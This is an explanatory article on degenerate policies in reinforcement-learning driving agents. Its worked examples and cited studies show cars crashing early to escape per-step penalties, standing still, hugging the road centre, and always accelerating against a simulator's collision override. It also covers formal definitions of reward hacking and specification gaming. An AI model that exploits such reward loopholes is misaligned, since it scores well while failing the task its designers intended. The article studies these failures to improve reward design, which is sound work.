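# Degenerate driving policies in reinforcement learning: crashing early, standing still and driving in circles

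## How a driving agent is trained and how its reward adds up

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score for the result, and a learning procedure adjusts the program to raise its scores. Researchers have used this method to train cars, nearly all simulated, to keep a lane, cross a junction or race round a track.

Training optimises only the total reward, so if something other than driving earns more, the car may well learn that instead. The three best-known results are cars that crash early to end a drive that is losing reward, cars that stand still because they earn reward for each moment that passes, and cars that circle to collect the same reward repeatedly. A degenerate policy is a learned way of acting, like these, that plainly fails at the trip but scores well on the training reward, or at least one that the learner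 gets stuck on. Whether a given reward leads to such a policy depends mostly on the total that each behaviour earns.

Almost all training happens in simulators. Learning to drive by trial and error takes far more experience than anyone could safely collect on real roads, as *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) points out, and simulated crashes hurt nobody. CARLA is an open-source simulator with photorealistic streets and motorways, weather, traffic and virtual cameras. TORCS (The Open Racing Car Simulator) is an open-source racing game that researchers adopted for testing driving agents. SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility) is an open-source traffic simulator that models each vehicle's movement through a road network but has no driver's-eye view. highway-env is a set of small, simple driving tasks, including motorway traffic and parking. PufferDrive is a fast simulator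 in which many cars learn at once, in a world made of objects such as vehicles and lanes.

More detailed simulators run more slowly. CARLA is relatively slow, which makes it awkward for very large-scale training. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports 300,000 training steps per second on a single graphics processor, which is more than eight hours of driving per second of computing if each step represents a tenth of a second. Cars trained in these simpler simulators can become good drivers. In Gigaflow, another fast simulator, they reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car collided or left the road.

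### From a single step to a return

The agent is the program that drives. The environment is everything the agent cannot change at will, including the road, the other cars and its own car's tyres. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then advances one step and returns the next state and a reward, which is a single number.

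States and actions differ widely between driving agents. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that use CARLA. Some of the agents in these papers take camera images or an overhead map as the state, while others take as few as four numbers (two for position, one for heading and one for speed). For actions, many agents output one number for steering and another for acceleration, with negative values for braking. Others only choose a manoeuvre, such as changing to the left lane, and a conventional controller operates the pedals.

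How much a per-step penalty adds up to over time depends on the length of a step. A penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to 1 per second if there are ten steps in a second, but only 0.05 per second if each step lasts two seconds. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards of ten driving papers and found steps ranging from 33 milliseconds to 2 seconds.

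The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Strictly, it gives every possible action a probability in every state. In current work it is usually a neural network, and training consists of changing the network's internal numbers. The quantity that training tries to push up is the return, the sum of the rewards over one attempt at the trip:

$$G = R_1 + R_2 + R_3 + \dots + R_T$$

Here $T$ is the last step. Summing the rewards makes braking worthwhile, because a car that slows for a pedestrian gives up some reward for speed now but avoids a large penalty two seconds later.

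Many learners count later rewards for less. They multiply each reward by a discount factor, written $\gamma$ and lying between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ instead of growing without limit. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined used 0.99, although for one of them the paper's first author only suspected this. One used 0.9 and one did not discount at all. Knox and colleagues leave discounting out of their own comparisons because a drive ends, so its rewards have a finite sum anyway, and because they regard the discount as an aid to the learning algorithm rather than part of the task.

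The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards if it keeps following its current policy. A car twenty metres short of its destination on an empty road is in a higher-value state than a car sliding towards a barrier. The learner has to estimate these values, and it does so partly by bootstrapping, which means using its own earlier estimates of future reward in place of rewards it has not yet seen.

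Actor-critic methods, a common family in driving research, show how the pieces fit. One network, the actor, holds the policy. A second, the critic, predicts values. In the simplest version the learner computes, after each step, how much better things went than the critic had predicted:

$$A = R + \gamma V(\text{next state}) - V(\text{present state})$$

Suppose the critic values the current state at 12, the car earns a reward of 1, and the critic values the next state at 14. With a discount factor of 0.99, $A = 1 + 0.99 \times 14 - 12 = 2.86$. Because $A$ is positive, the learner makes that action slightly more probable in similar states; if $A$ were negative, it would make the action less probable. The learner also corrects the critic, then repeats the process millions of times. Each change is small and based on what the car has tried.

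### How an attempt ends

An episode is one attempt at driving, from a starting position to some ending, after which the simulator puts the car back at a start. In the papers that Delavari and colleagues reviewed, an episode usually ends when the car reaches the goal, collides, strays too far from the lane or off the road (often by more than two or three metres), or runs out of time. Some researchers also end the episode when the car runs a red light, drives the wrong way, or fails to move for about 30 to 60 seconds.

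Designers make different choices about whether a crash ends an episode. MetaDrive, another open-source simulator, normally ends an episode when the car hits a vehicle or an object. In its variant for safety research, the car carries on after such a crash because, according to MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, ending episodes very frequently would make the training too hard to complete.

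An episode can end by termination or truncation. Termination means the task is over because the car has arrived or crashed, so the learner counts all future reward as zero. Truncation means something outside the task, such as a time limit, cut the episode short. The car would have continued to collect reward, so the learner still counts the future reward it estimates.

Termination and truncation differ by one term in the learner's target for the last step. *Handling Time Limits*, part of the documentation for Gymnasium, a widely used interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments, gives the rule. After termination, the target is the reward $R$ alone. After truncation, it is $R$ plus the discounted value of the state where the episode was cut off. If the critic estimates that a clear stretch of road will bring another 30 in reward, the target includes that 30, discounted,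 after truncation but not after termination.

The confusion arises over time limits. They exist partly for practical reasons, such as stopping an agent from wandering in circles forever or doing nothing (Farama Foundation, *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*). Such a limit is not part of the task, so reaching it counts as truncation. But a limit can also be part of the task, as when a car has eight seconds to cross a junction. Running out of time is then a failure and counts as termination. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2018) argues that in this case the agent must be able to observe the time remaining, because otherwise two situations with very different prospects look identical to it.

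Older versions of the interface sent the learner a single signal, "done", for both kinds of ending, and many programmers treated every ending as termination. In July 2022, the Farama Foundation checked the top four search results for tutorials on one popular algorithm and found that only one handled the distinction correctly. The current interface sends separate signals, and MetaDrive by default reports reaching its own step limit as truncation.

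### What designers put into a driving reward

A driving reward is usually a sum of several terms. Most designs include a progress term, which rewards distance covered, speed, or getting nearer to the destination. For example, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2017), who introduced CARLA, gave the agent a reward of 1 for each metre gained along the shortest route to the goal.

Some designs also add or subtract a fixed amount of reward at every step. A living penalty is a fixed negative reward at every step, usually meant to make the car hurry. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) subtracted 0.1 every tenth of a second for this reason, according to Knox and colleagues. Their car chose an action only every 0.4 seconds, so it lost 0.4 per decision. A survival bonus is a fixed positive reward at every step until the episode ends, whatever the car achieves. Delavari and colleagues mention one, a small reward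 for each step without a collision. Huegle and colleagues (2019) gave a reward of 1 per step, but their task never ended, so the car had no ending to delay.

The agent also receives one-off amounts, such as a penalty for a collision or a bonus for reaching the goal. Their sizes differ widely between papers. In the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined, one goal bonus was 1 and another was 100. The collision penalty was 10 in several papers, and one paper set it at 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. The effect of these amounts depends on the rest of the reward, so a penalty of 10 is severe if the agent earns 5 on an ordinary drive but trivial if it earns 500.

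The remaining common terms concern how the car drives. Lane-centre terms reduce the reward as the car drifts sideways, and steering terms penalise large or abrupt movements of the wheel. Knox and colleagues class many of these as reward shaping, which is extra reward that guides learning rather than measuring the outcome wanted.

MetaDrive's full published reward, with its default values, shows how the terms combine. On an ordinary step, the car earns 1 for each metre it moves forward along its lane, plus 0.1 times its speed as a fraction of 80 km/h. A car that covers one metre during a step at 40 km/h earns 1 + 0.05 = 1.05. An optional factor shrinks the progress reward when the car is away from the lane centre. On the step that ends the episode, the car instead receives 10 for arriving, or −5 for leaving the road or hitting a vehicle or an object. Over a 200-metre trip, the progress term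 adds up to about 200. Arriving is presumably the goal, but its bonus makes up less than a twentieth of the return.

Other designs use fewer terms. In most of the tasks that highway-env's *Rewards* covers, the reward is a speed term minus a collision term, rescaled to between 0 and 1 at every step. It has no term for reaching a destination.

### An example road

With all these reward terms, it is hard to see what each one does. A much simpler road isolates the effect of rewarding or penalizing the agent as time passes.

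On this road a normal drive reaches the goal in 100 steps, and the time limit is 500. A deliberate crash can happen at step 10. Reaching the goal adds 50 to the total reward and a collision subtracts 20. The car also receives a constant $b$ at every step, including the last. A positive $b$ is a survival bonus and a negative $b$ is a living penalty. There is no discounting, and no reward for progress, speed or tidy steering.

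Nothing more comes in after any ending. That applies to the time limit as well, which on this road belongs to the task and counts as termination, so the state has to include the number of steps left. The car has three plain options:

| What the car does | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Drives to the goal | 100 | $100b + 50$ |
| Stands still until time runs out | 500 | $500b$ |
| Crashes on purpose at step 10 | 10 | $10b - 20$ |

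Each return is $b$ times the length of the episode, plus the reward for how the episode ends. When $b$ is zero, the three returns are 50, 0 and −20, which matches a passenger's order of preference.

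## What makes a policy degenerate, and when the reward is to blame

If $b$ is 1 on the example road, a normal drive earns 150 and standing still earns 500. A learner that settles on standing still is then working correctly, and the mistake is in the choice of $b$. But a car may also stand still when $b$ is 0, although standing still then earns nothing and driving earns 50. Watching the car is therefore not enough to tell whether the reward is to blame.

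Both policies can count as degenerate, the first because it scores well and the second if the learner is stuck on it. To judge that a car plainly fails at the trip, we need a standard other than the reward, such as whether a passenger would arrive unharmed and in reasonable time. Otherwise every policy with a high return would be a success by definition.

Some researchers call a policy degenerate even when the reward is not to blame. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach, an earlier CARLA driving agent, with the same reward but a learning rate 25 times higher, so that each update changed the network far more. Its driving score, the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction, fell from 22 to 2, and they call the resulting policy degenerate.

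A reward can also be plainly at fault when the car still completes its trip. The agent in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* lost reward for crossing a stop line while the light was red, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction, so the car sometimes drove around it in the oncoming lane. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% to this. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA and the training reward used different rules. CARLA records a violation if the light turns red before the car has fully entered the junction, even if it has already crossed the line, whereas in training the car lost reward only for touching the line while the light was red.

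### Five explanations for the same stopped car

The simplest explanation for a degenerate policy is that the reward gives bad driving the highest return. Better training then makes the driving worse. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming* that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would miss.

Alternatively, good driving earns more, but the learner is stuck in a local optimum, a policy that small changes make worse although a very different policy would score higher. The example road shows how this can happen. Let $b$ be 0, and suppose that a half-trained car, if it sets off, reaches the goal with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes. Its expected return is

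$$50p - 20(1-p) = 70p - 20$$

Standing still earns a reward of 0, so setting off is better on average only if $p$ is above 2/7, or about 29%. A car that arrives one time in five gets more reward by standing still, but then it gets no practice. If the collision penalty were 200 instead of 20, the car would have to arrive more than 80% of the time for setting off to be better.

Knox and colleagues discuss this as an objection to heavy collision penalties. They suggest starting with a competent policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. *MILER* (2026) describes a driving agent trained in the second way. Its penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving rise over the first 2% of training, to keep the agent from settling into standing still. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes another option,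 which is to remove a car when it collides, without any penalty. The car loses its chance of reaching the goal, but the learner's value estimates cannot become too low.

Jaeger and colleagues saw a car get stuck like this. They trained on Roach's reward twice, once with 256 samples per update and once with 1,024. The driving score was 34 with the smaller batches and 2 with the larger ones. On many routes, the car trained with larger batches did not drive, so it collected the rewards for position and orientation but gave up most of the reward for speed. The reward alone cannot explain this failure, since the same reward produced a much better driver with smaller batches. They suggest that larger batches make the updates less random, which makes it easier to get stuck.

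Training may also have been too short. By the end of the run with larger batches, the car had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer. The only sure way to tell whether a policy is stuck or still learning is to keep training, and even then the result can be mixed. Jaeger and colleagues found that after about 2 million samples, Roach waited at green lights. It received reward for standing at a red light, and CARLA's lights are red most of the time, so it could easily collect more reward by waiting through the short green phase. In many training runs the car later stopped doing this, but a fully trained one still slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light, presumably to catch the next red.

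A programming error can also make a car stop. If the code treats a time limit as a termination, the learner's value estimates will be wrong even when the reward is sound.

Finally, the car may be right to stop, so an automatic check for faulty stops should not count every stop as a fault. Knox and colleagues describe an agent by Toromanoff and colleagues (2020) whose episode ended if it stood still, unless it was behind an obstacle or waiting at a red light. The self-play researchers placed a pedestrian beside a crosswalk in 64 test scenes, and their car stopped in 39% of them, although its reward had no term for yielding to pedestrians.

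A stop can also be correct at first and become a fault when it lasts too long. In CARLA, the same car sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle and met another one coming the other way. Both correctly braked, but then neither moved again. The car also stopped on some tight turns where it had room to continue. The researchers suspect that these turns were unlike any on its training map of Tartu, Estonia. None of the five explanations quite covers the stops on tight turns, since longer training on the same map might not have helped.

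### The stopped car that never had a reward

Behaviour cloning trains a network to copy a recorded driver. It involves no reward, yet cars trained this way also stop and stay stopped.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, recorded an automated expert driving in CARLA. They trained a network to reproduce the expert's steering, throttle and braking from a camera image, the car's speed and an instruction such as "take the next right". In the recordings, a stationary car, such as one waiting at a red light, nearly always stays stationary, so the network learns to associate low speed with no throttle. Once the car has stopped for any reason, its zero speed becomes a cue to remain stopped. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

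To measure it, they counted the failed episodes in which the car stood still with no throttle for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures grew as the networks were trained on more data, from 2 to 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. Extra hours of ordinary driving mostly repeat what the recordings already contain, including time spent waiting.

To fix this, they made the network also predict the car's speed from the image, so that it would rely more on what the camera shows. In an unfamiliar town with new weather and no traffic, the success rate rose from 66% to 90%. In dense traffic it rose from 13% to 24%, and some cars still got stuck. Later, *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes the same halting near zero speed, and *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) calls the wider fault, in which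 a network mistakes a correlation for a cause, a persistent challenge. A stopped car is therefore weak evidence of a bad reward unless the car learned from a reward.

### Comparing a drive with a repaired copy

When there is a reward, Knox and colleagues offer a test that needs no further training. It compares the return of the observed trajectory, meaning the full sequence of states and actions in one drive, with the return of the same trajectory changed as little as possible to remove the fault. If the faulty version has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

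Suppose a car on the example road stands still for 60 steps at an empty junction before reaching the goal. The whole trip takes 160 steps, so its return is $160b + 50$. Without the wait, the return would be $100b + 50$.

| Value of $b$ | Return with the wait | Return without the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82 | 70 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| −0.2 | 18 | 30 |

With $b$ at 0.2, the wait adds 12 to the return, so the survival bonus is probably the cause. With $b$ at −0.2, the wait subtracts 12, so something else is the cause, perhaps short training or a bug. The tie at 0 comes from a different flaw, which is that nothing in this reward makes a punctual arrival better than a late one. Knox and colleagues call this a missing attribute.

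The test's weakness is that it compares two drives whose outcomes are already settled, while a learner faces uncertain outcomes. The repaired drive crosses the junction safely, but a half-trained car might crash there half the time. Waiting could then be its better option, even though the repaired drive scores higher. The test can show that the reward does not directly favor the fault, but the balance of risks may still keep the learner from adopting the repaired behavior.

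*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani et al., 2025) later extended the comparison from one pair of drives to many. It proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a rank correlation between a person's ranking of drives and the reward's ranking, which runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. On the example road, a passenger would rank driving above standing still and standing still above crashing. When $b$ is 1, the reward reverses one of the three pairs and keeps two, so the coefficient is $(2-1)/3$, or about 0.33. The coefficient counts reversed pairs but ignores how much they matter, so this value seems rather high for a reward that gives a car 500 for standing still.

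The coefficient still appears to help designers. In a user study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) found that people guided by it produced rewards that led to higher success rates and reported a 30% lower mental workload. The work remained laborious, with participants going through 40 iterations of their designs.

### Hackable rewards

A more general approach is to compare the training reward with the true reward, the one that would capture everything the designer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under two rewards. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

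$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A pair of reward functions is hackable if switching from some policy to another improves the return under one reward and worsens it under the other. If no two policies meet this condition, the pair is unhackable. Two policies with equal returns under either reward do not meet it.

The paper's main result covers the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random with any probabilities. On this set, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The abstract mentions only the second case. The same condition applies when the set is restricted to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic.

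The example road shows why random choice makes such a difference. Let the true reward be the one with $b = 0$, and train the car with a tiny survival bonus, $b = 0.05$:

| Policy | True return ($b = 0$) | Training return ($b = 0.05$) |
|---|---|---|
| Drives to the goal | 50 | 55 |
| Stands still | 0 | 25 |
| Crashes at step 10 | −20 | −19.5 |
| Crashes at step 10 half the time, otherwise reaches the goal | 15 | 17.75 |

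The two rewards put the first three policies in the same order, so the pair is unhackable on that small set. The orders differ once the fourth policy is included. A car that arrives half the time scores higher than one that stands still under the true reward (15 against 0) but lower under the training reward (17.75 against 25).

Changing the probability of a crash moves the expected return smoothly between the return for crashing and the return for arriving. Under the true reward, a policy that mixes the two outcomes has the same expected return as standing still when the car arrives 29% of the time. Under the training reward, the break-even point is about 60%. Between these two probabilities, the true reward ranks the mixed policy above standing still, while the training reward ranks it below. To avoid such reversals for every policy, the two rewards would need the same break-even point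 in every case, and then they would rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues use essentially this argument for policies that can pick a plan at the start and stick to it, but they need a longer proof for policies that depend only on the current state.

This makes practically every usable driving reward hackable. Nobody can write down the true reward for a car, which would have to weigh arrival time, comfort, traffic law and much else, and a simplified version will almost never rank all policies in the same order. The example also suggests a practical problem, because a bonus of 0.05 per step leaves the normal drive well ahead of standing still, but a half-trained car now has to arrive 60% of the time, instead of 29%, before setting off scores higher than standing still.

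But a car trained on a hackable reward may still learn to drive well. The disagreement may involve policies that training never reaches, or differences too small to matter. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward is far from certain to cause hacking. They suggest that future work could ignore disagreements below some size. Their theorem also assumes a finite number of states and actions, while many driving simulators use continuous positions and speeds. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, add that hackability does not determine whether the resulting policy is beneficial or harmful. They compare the policy with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. By that measure, a car that stands still is useless but does no harm, while a car that crashes is harmful.

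Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find the definition too restrictive and propose one that depends on a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The training reward must first correlate with the true reward in the situations that the base policy meets. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the training reward then produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed correlated with short commutes as long as cars drove in a human-like way. When they trained autonomous cars to maximise the training reward, the true reward fell below that of the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

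Laidlaw and colleagues' definition suits degenerate driving better, because a car that never moves would do worse than almost any human driver, while one that takes corners a little wide might not. However, the result depends on the choice of base policy, and even a bad driving policy would pass if the base policy were poor enough.

Knox and colleagues argue that the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" unfairly blame the agent for correctly optimising a flawed reward, and they prefer to speak of loopholes. They disagree less than it seems with researchers who use such terms. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, such as a boat circling for points instead of finishing its race, and they too blame the task specification rather than the learning algorithm. Skalse and colleagues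 apply "hackable" to a pair of rewards, not to an agent. Knox and colleagues' objection is strongest when bad driving earns the highest return. A learner stuck in a local optimum has not optimised its reward correctly, so the training is partly to blame.

### The racing car that kept to the middle

A mild case shows how much these definitions let in. Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a car in a realistic rally game, using only the camera view and the car's speed. At each frame it received

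$$R = v(\cos\alpha - d)$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\alpha$ the angle between the car's heading and the road, and $d$ the distance from the middle of the road. The trained car averaged 73 km/h over three difficult tracks and even learned to drift with the handbrake. But it did not take the inside of bends as a racing driver would. Jaritz and colleagues give two reasons: the network lacks anticipation, and the car always tries to stay in the centre of the track.

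The second reason follows from the formula. When the car points straight along the road, $\cos\alpha$ is 1 and the reward is $v(1-d)$. A car in the middle earns $v$ per frame. At $d = 0.3$ it earns $0.7v$, so it would have to go 43% faster to earn as much. A better line through a bend is unlikely to add that much speed, and cutting across the road also lowers $\cos\alpha$. By this calculation, staying in the centre usually earns more than taking the racing line, which indicates a loophole under the test of Knox and colleagues. They cite this car as an example of a learned loophole. The reward is also hackable with respect to lap time, since a faster lap can earn less.

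The policy misses the racing line, but it is not degenerate, because the car gets round the track at a respectable speed. The reward does not fully explain the error, because a network that cannot anticipate the next bend might miss the line under any reward.

The centre term addressed a flaw in an earlier reward by Mnih and colleagues (2016), which depended only on speed and angle. With that reward, the car could slide along the guard rail without an angle penalty, because the rail runs parallel to the road. In a comparison on a single track, Jaritz and colleagues recorded 9.2 hits per kilometre at 106 km/h with the earlier reward and 2.3 hits per kilometre at 91 km/h with their own. They also tried penalising distance only beyond the edge of the road, which left the car free to use the full width, but this version performed worst of their three rewards with a distance term.

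## Crashing early to escape a penalty paid at every step

With a living penalty of 1 on the example road ($b = -1$), a normal drive returns −100 + 50 = −50 and standing still returns −500. Crashing on purpose at step 10 returns −10 − 20 = −30, which beats both. The penalty is meant to make the car hurry, but on this road crashing is the fastest way to stop losing reward, so a learner that successfully maximizes return will crash.

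Raising the collision penalty from 20 to 60 makes the normal drive better than the crash, with a return of −50 against −70. The two returns are equal at a penalty of 40, because after step 10 the normal drive loses another 90 in step penalties and gains a bonus of 50.

To put this generally, let $c$ be the living penalty, $N$ the number of further steps that a drive to the goal would take, and $B$ the goal bonus. Let $E$ be the exit cost, the smallest penalty at which the car can end the episode on purpose. Without discounting, crashing pays when

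$$E < cN - B$$

The right-hand side shrinks as the car nears the goal, so the incentive to crash is strongest at the start. With a collision penalty of 20, a car that gets past step 30 gets a higher return by finishing the trip than by crashing, since fewer than 70 steps remain and the bonus offsets the step penalties for 50 of them.

The penalty for ending an episode early can be smaller than the collision penalty. In the reward of Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, as Knox and colleagues list it, leaving the lane also ends the episode but carries a penalty of 1 instead of 10, although the speed term in that reward normally outweighs the living penalty. *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aradi, 2020) describes designs that end the episode before any accident, for example when the car gets too close to another vehicle. If such an ending carries a smaller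 penalty than a crash, the inequality should use that smaller penalty.

With a discount factor $\gamma$, later penalties count for less, and so does the goal bonus:

$$E < c(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^N) - \gamma^N B$$

At step 10 of the example road, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the remaining step penalties add up to 58.9 and the bonus is worth 20.2. Crashing therefore gives a higher return if its penalty is below 38.7, close to the threshold of 40 without discounting. Discounting matters much more on long trips, because the sum in brackets cannot exceed $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 here. If the goal were still 1,000 steps away, crashing would give a higher return for any crash penalty up to 950 without discounting, but only up to about 99 with it.

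### Why a poor driver gives up first

A collision penalty of 60 is enough for a car that can already drive. Suppose instead that the car reaches the goal with probability $q$ and otherwise crashes by accident at step 50. Arriving returns −50 and the accident returns −50 − 60 = −110, so the expected return from setting off is

$$-50q - 110(1-q) = -110 + 60q$$

A deliberate crash at step 10 returns −70. Setting off is better only if $q$ is above two thirds.

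At the start of training, $q$ is close to zero, since a car that steers more or less at random rarely reaches the end of the road. Nearly every attempt ends in a crash, and early crashes bring a smaller total penalty than late ones, so the learner makes early crashes more probable. Improving from arriving 10% of the time to 30% raises the expected return only from −104 to −92, which is still 22 below the deliberate crash.

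The failure can then persist, because a car that crashes at step 10 nearly every time gets little practice on the rest of the road and is stuck in a local optimum. With a collision penalty of 20, crashing actually scores higher than driving well, at −30 against −50 for a car that always arrives. Starting training from a policy that already drives competently could distinguish the two problems. The car should keep driving if the penalty is 60, but gradually unlearn how if it is 20.

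*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows the same kind of problem in a much simpler task, balancing a pendulum upright. The study plotted how the total cost changed with the controller. When the simulation added a cost at every step and stopped once the pendulum strayed too far, ending the episode quickly was a separate local optimum. A penalty for ending early, or a bonus for each step survived, reduced the problem. With the bonus, stopping the simulation early helped because it removed other local optima, such as letting the pendulum hang.

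### How large a collision penalty would have to be

A larger collision penalty can discourage deliberate crashes, but it has little effect on a car that is likely to crash anyway. On the example road, with a collision penalty of $K$, setting off beats a deliberate crash when the probability of success, $q$, is above $40/K$. The 40 is the living penalty saved by crashing at step 10 instead of step 50. $K$ affects the comparison only through the attempts that succeed, because a car that fails incurs it either way.

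Doubling $K$ halves the skill that the car needs, but only up to a point, because standing still returns −500 whatever the collision penalty is:

| Collision penalty | Best alternative to setting off | Arrival rate above which setting off is better |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Crash at step 10 | None |
| 60 | Crash at step 10 | 67% |
| 200 | Crash at step 10 | 20% |
| 490 | Either | 8% |
| 1,000 | Stand still | 55% |
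| 5,000 | Stand still | 91% |

When the crash penalty is above 490, a beginner no longer gains by crashing on purpose, but it does better to stay parked than to risk an accident. For a car that arrives less than about 8% of the time, setting off on this road is never worthwhile, however large or small the crash penalty is.

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) reports an overshoot of this kind. The researchers trained cars to merge and to turn across traffic in a simple two-dimensional simulator, with a collision penalty of 50. To get safer driving, they first tried much larger penalties, such as 1,000, but the cars became overly cautious and often did not attempt the manoeuvre. The reward had no living penalty. It encouraged speed by shrinking the success bonus over time, from nearly 60 for an immediate finish towards 10 for a very late one. A waiting car lost nothing it already had, so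 standing still was a less heavily penalised way to avoid a crash than on the example road.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* explains how penalties produce this caution. A car that acts at random hits a road edge far more often than it reaches a goal, so most of the feedback is negative, and the learner lowers the probability of whatever actions preceded it, including accelerating. The paper suggests making sure the car also gets enough positive feedback early on, for instance by placing some goals close by. A living penalty makes that harder, since even an uneventful drive then loses reward.

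The collision penalty needed also grows with the length of the trip. If the goal is 200 steps away instead of 100, a normal drive returns −150, and the penalty has to exceed 140 instead of 40 for even a perfect driver to prefer arriving to crashing early. A simulator that mixes short and long routes needs a penalty large enough for the longest, but on the short routes that penalty may be large enough to make an agent early in training stand still.

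Jaeger and colleagues avoid the tuning problem in their CARLA reward by leaving out the living penalty. At each step, the car earns the percentage of the route it has just completed, multiplied by factors that reduce the reward for poor driving. A collision or red-light violation brings a penalty of 1 and ends the episode. Driving off the road also ends the episode, but with no added penalty. In each case, the car loses the reward it could have earned on the rest of the route, so the loss from crashing grows with the remaining distance without anyone having to set it.

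### Living penalties that nobody chose

A reward that is always negative can have the same effect without a fixed time penalty, because it penalizes the car for every step it stays in the episode. This is true even if each part of the reward looks like a reasonable measure of driving quality.

Some forms of imitation learning give the agent a reason to crash early. They first infer a reward from recorded behaviour and then train the agent on it. In one common method, a second network estimates the probability that a step came from the expert, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability. The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative, so the agent loses reward at every step, however well it imitates. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the result termination bias, a tendency to end the episode as soon as possible.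 The bias does no visible harm when finishing the task is the quickest way to end the episode, but if something else is quicker, such as crashing, the agent may do that instead.

One fix is to also learn a reward for the finished state, so that the end of an episode no longer counts as zero by default. But this can fail when a task can end in several ways. A car enters the same finished state whether it arrives at its destination or crashes, so a reward for that state cannot distinguish the two outcomes.

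*DERAIL* (2020) contains a small test for the bias, adapted from an example by Kostrikov and colleagues (2018). The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or go to a third state that ends the episode. In one version every step earns −1, so leaving is correct, and in the other every step earns +1, so staying is correct. A learner biased towards leaving does well in the first version and badly in the second, so testing it only in the first would make it look better than it is. The same could happen with a car on an empty road where the only ending is the goal, because a car that has learned to end the episode would behave the same as one that has learned to reach the goal.

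Some trained cars crash for reasons other than escaping a penalty. *BXRL* (2026) describes a car on a simulated motorway that learned, within the first million steps of training, to avoid collisions by slowing down and keeping to the rightmost lane. From about 4 million steps onwards it learned to speed up, and its collisions increased. The paper's explanation is that the car gained more reward from the extra speed than it lost through collisions. This car risked crashing to earn more, and a crash cut its earnings short, whereas a car escaping a penalty is losing reward before the crash and gains by crashing sooner. Looking at the rewards just before impact should usually tell the two apart.

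### The ring road

Well-documented cases of driving policies crashing early to escape a per-step penalty are hard to find. The clearest is in *SUMO RL Mixed Traffic*, a software project that trained one car to follow a lead vehicle around a single-lane ring. The lead vehicle changes speed at random, and the trained car controls only its own acceleration. Each episode lasts at most 5,000 steps of 0.1 seconds, or 500 seconds, according to *Problem Formulation* in the project's documentation.

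The reward was the sum of three penalties, divided by 100. Each penalty grew with the square of one quantity: the error in the vehicles' speeds, the error in the car's gap to the vehicle ahead, or the car's acceleration. The highest possible reward was 0, for perfect driving.

According to *Reward Redesign*, the car did not crash at first. It learned to request a constant acceleration of about 1.5 metres per second squared, and it still followed the lead vehicle reasonably well. The developers had left on SUMO's collision protection, which silently lowers any commanded speed that would cause a crash. They compared the commanded and actual speeds at each step and found that SUMO had overridden 4,829 of 4,872 commands (99.1%), by an average of 0.17 metres per second. Accelerating at 1.5 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second adds only 0.15 metres per second, so SUMO was typically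 cancelling the whole increase.

SUMO allowed the car to brake unnecessarily, but doing so reduced its reward. Always accelerating was therefore a sensible response to the simulator. The developers tried three learning algorithms, and all of them produced some version of this policy.

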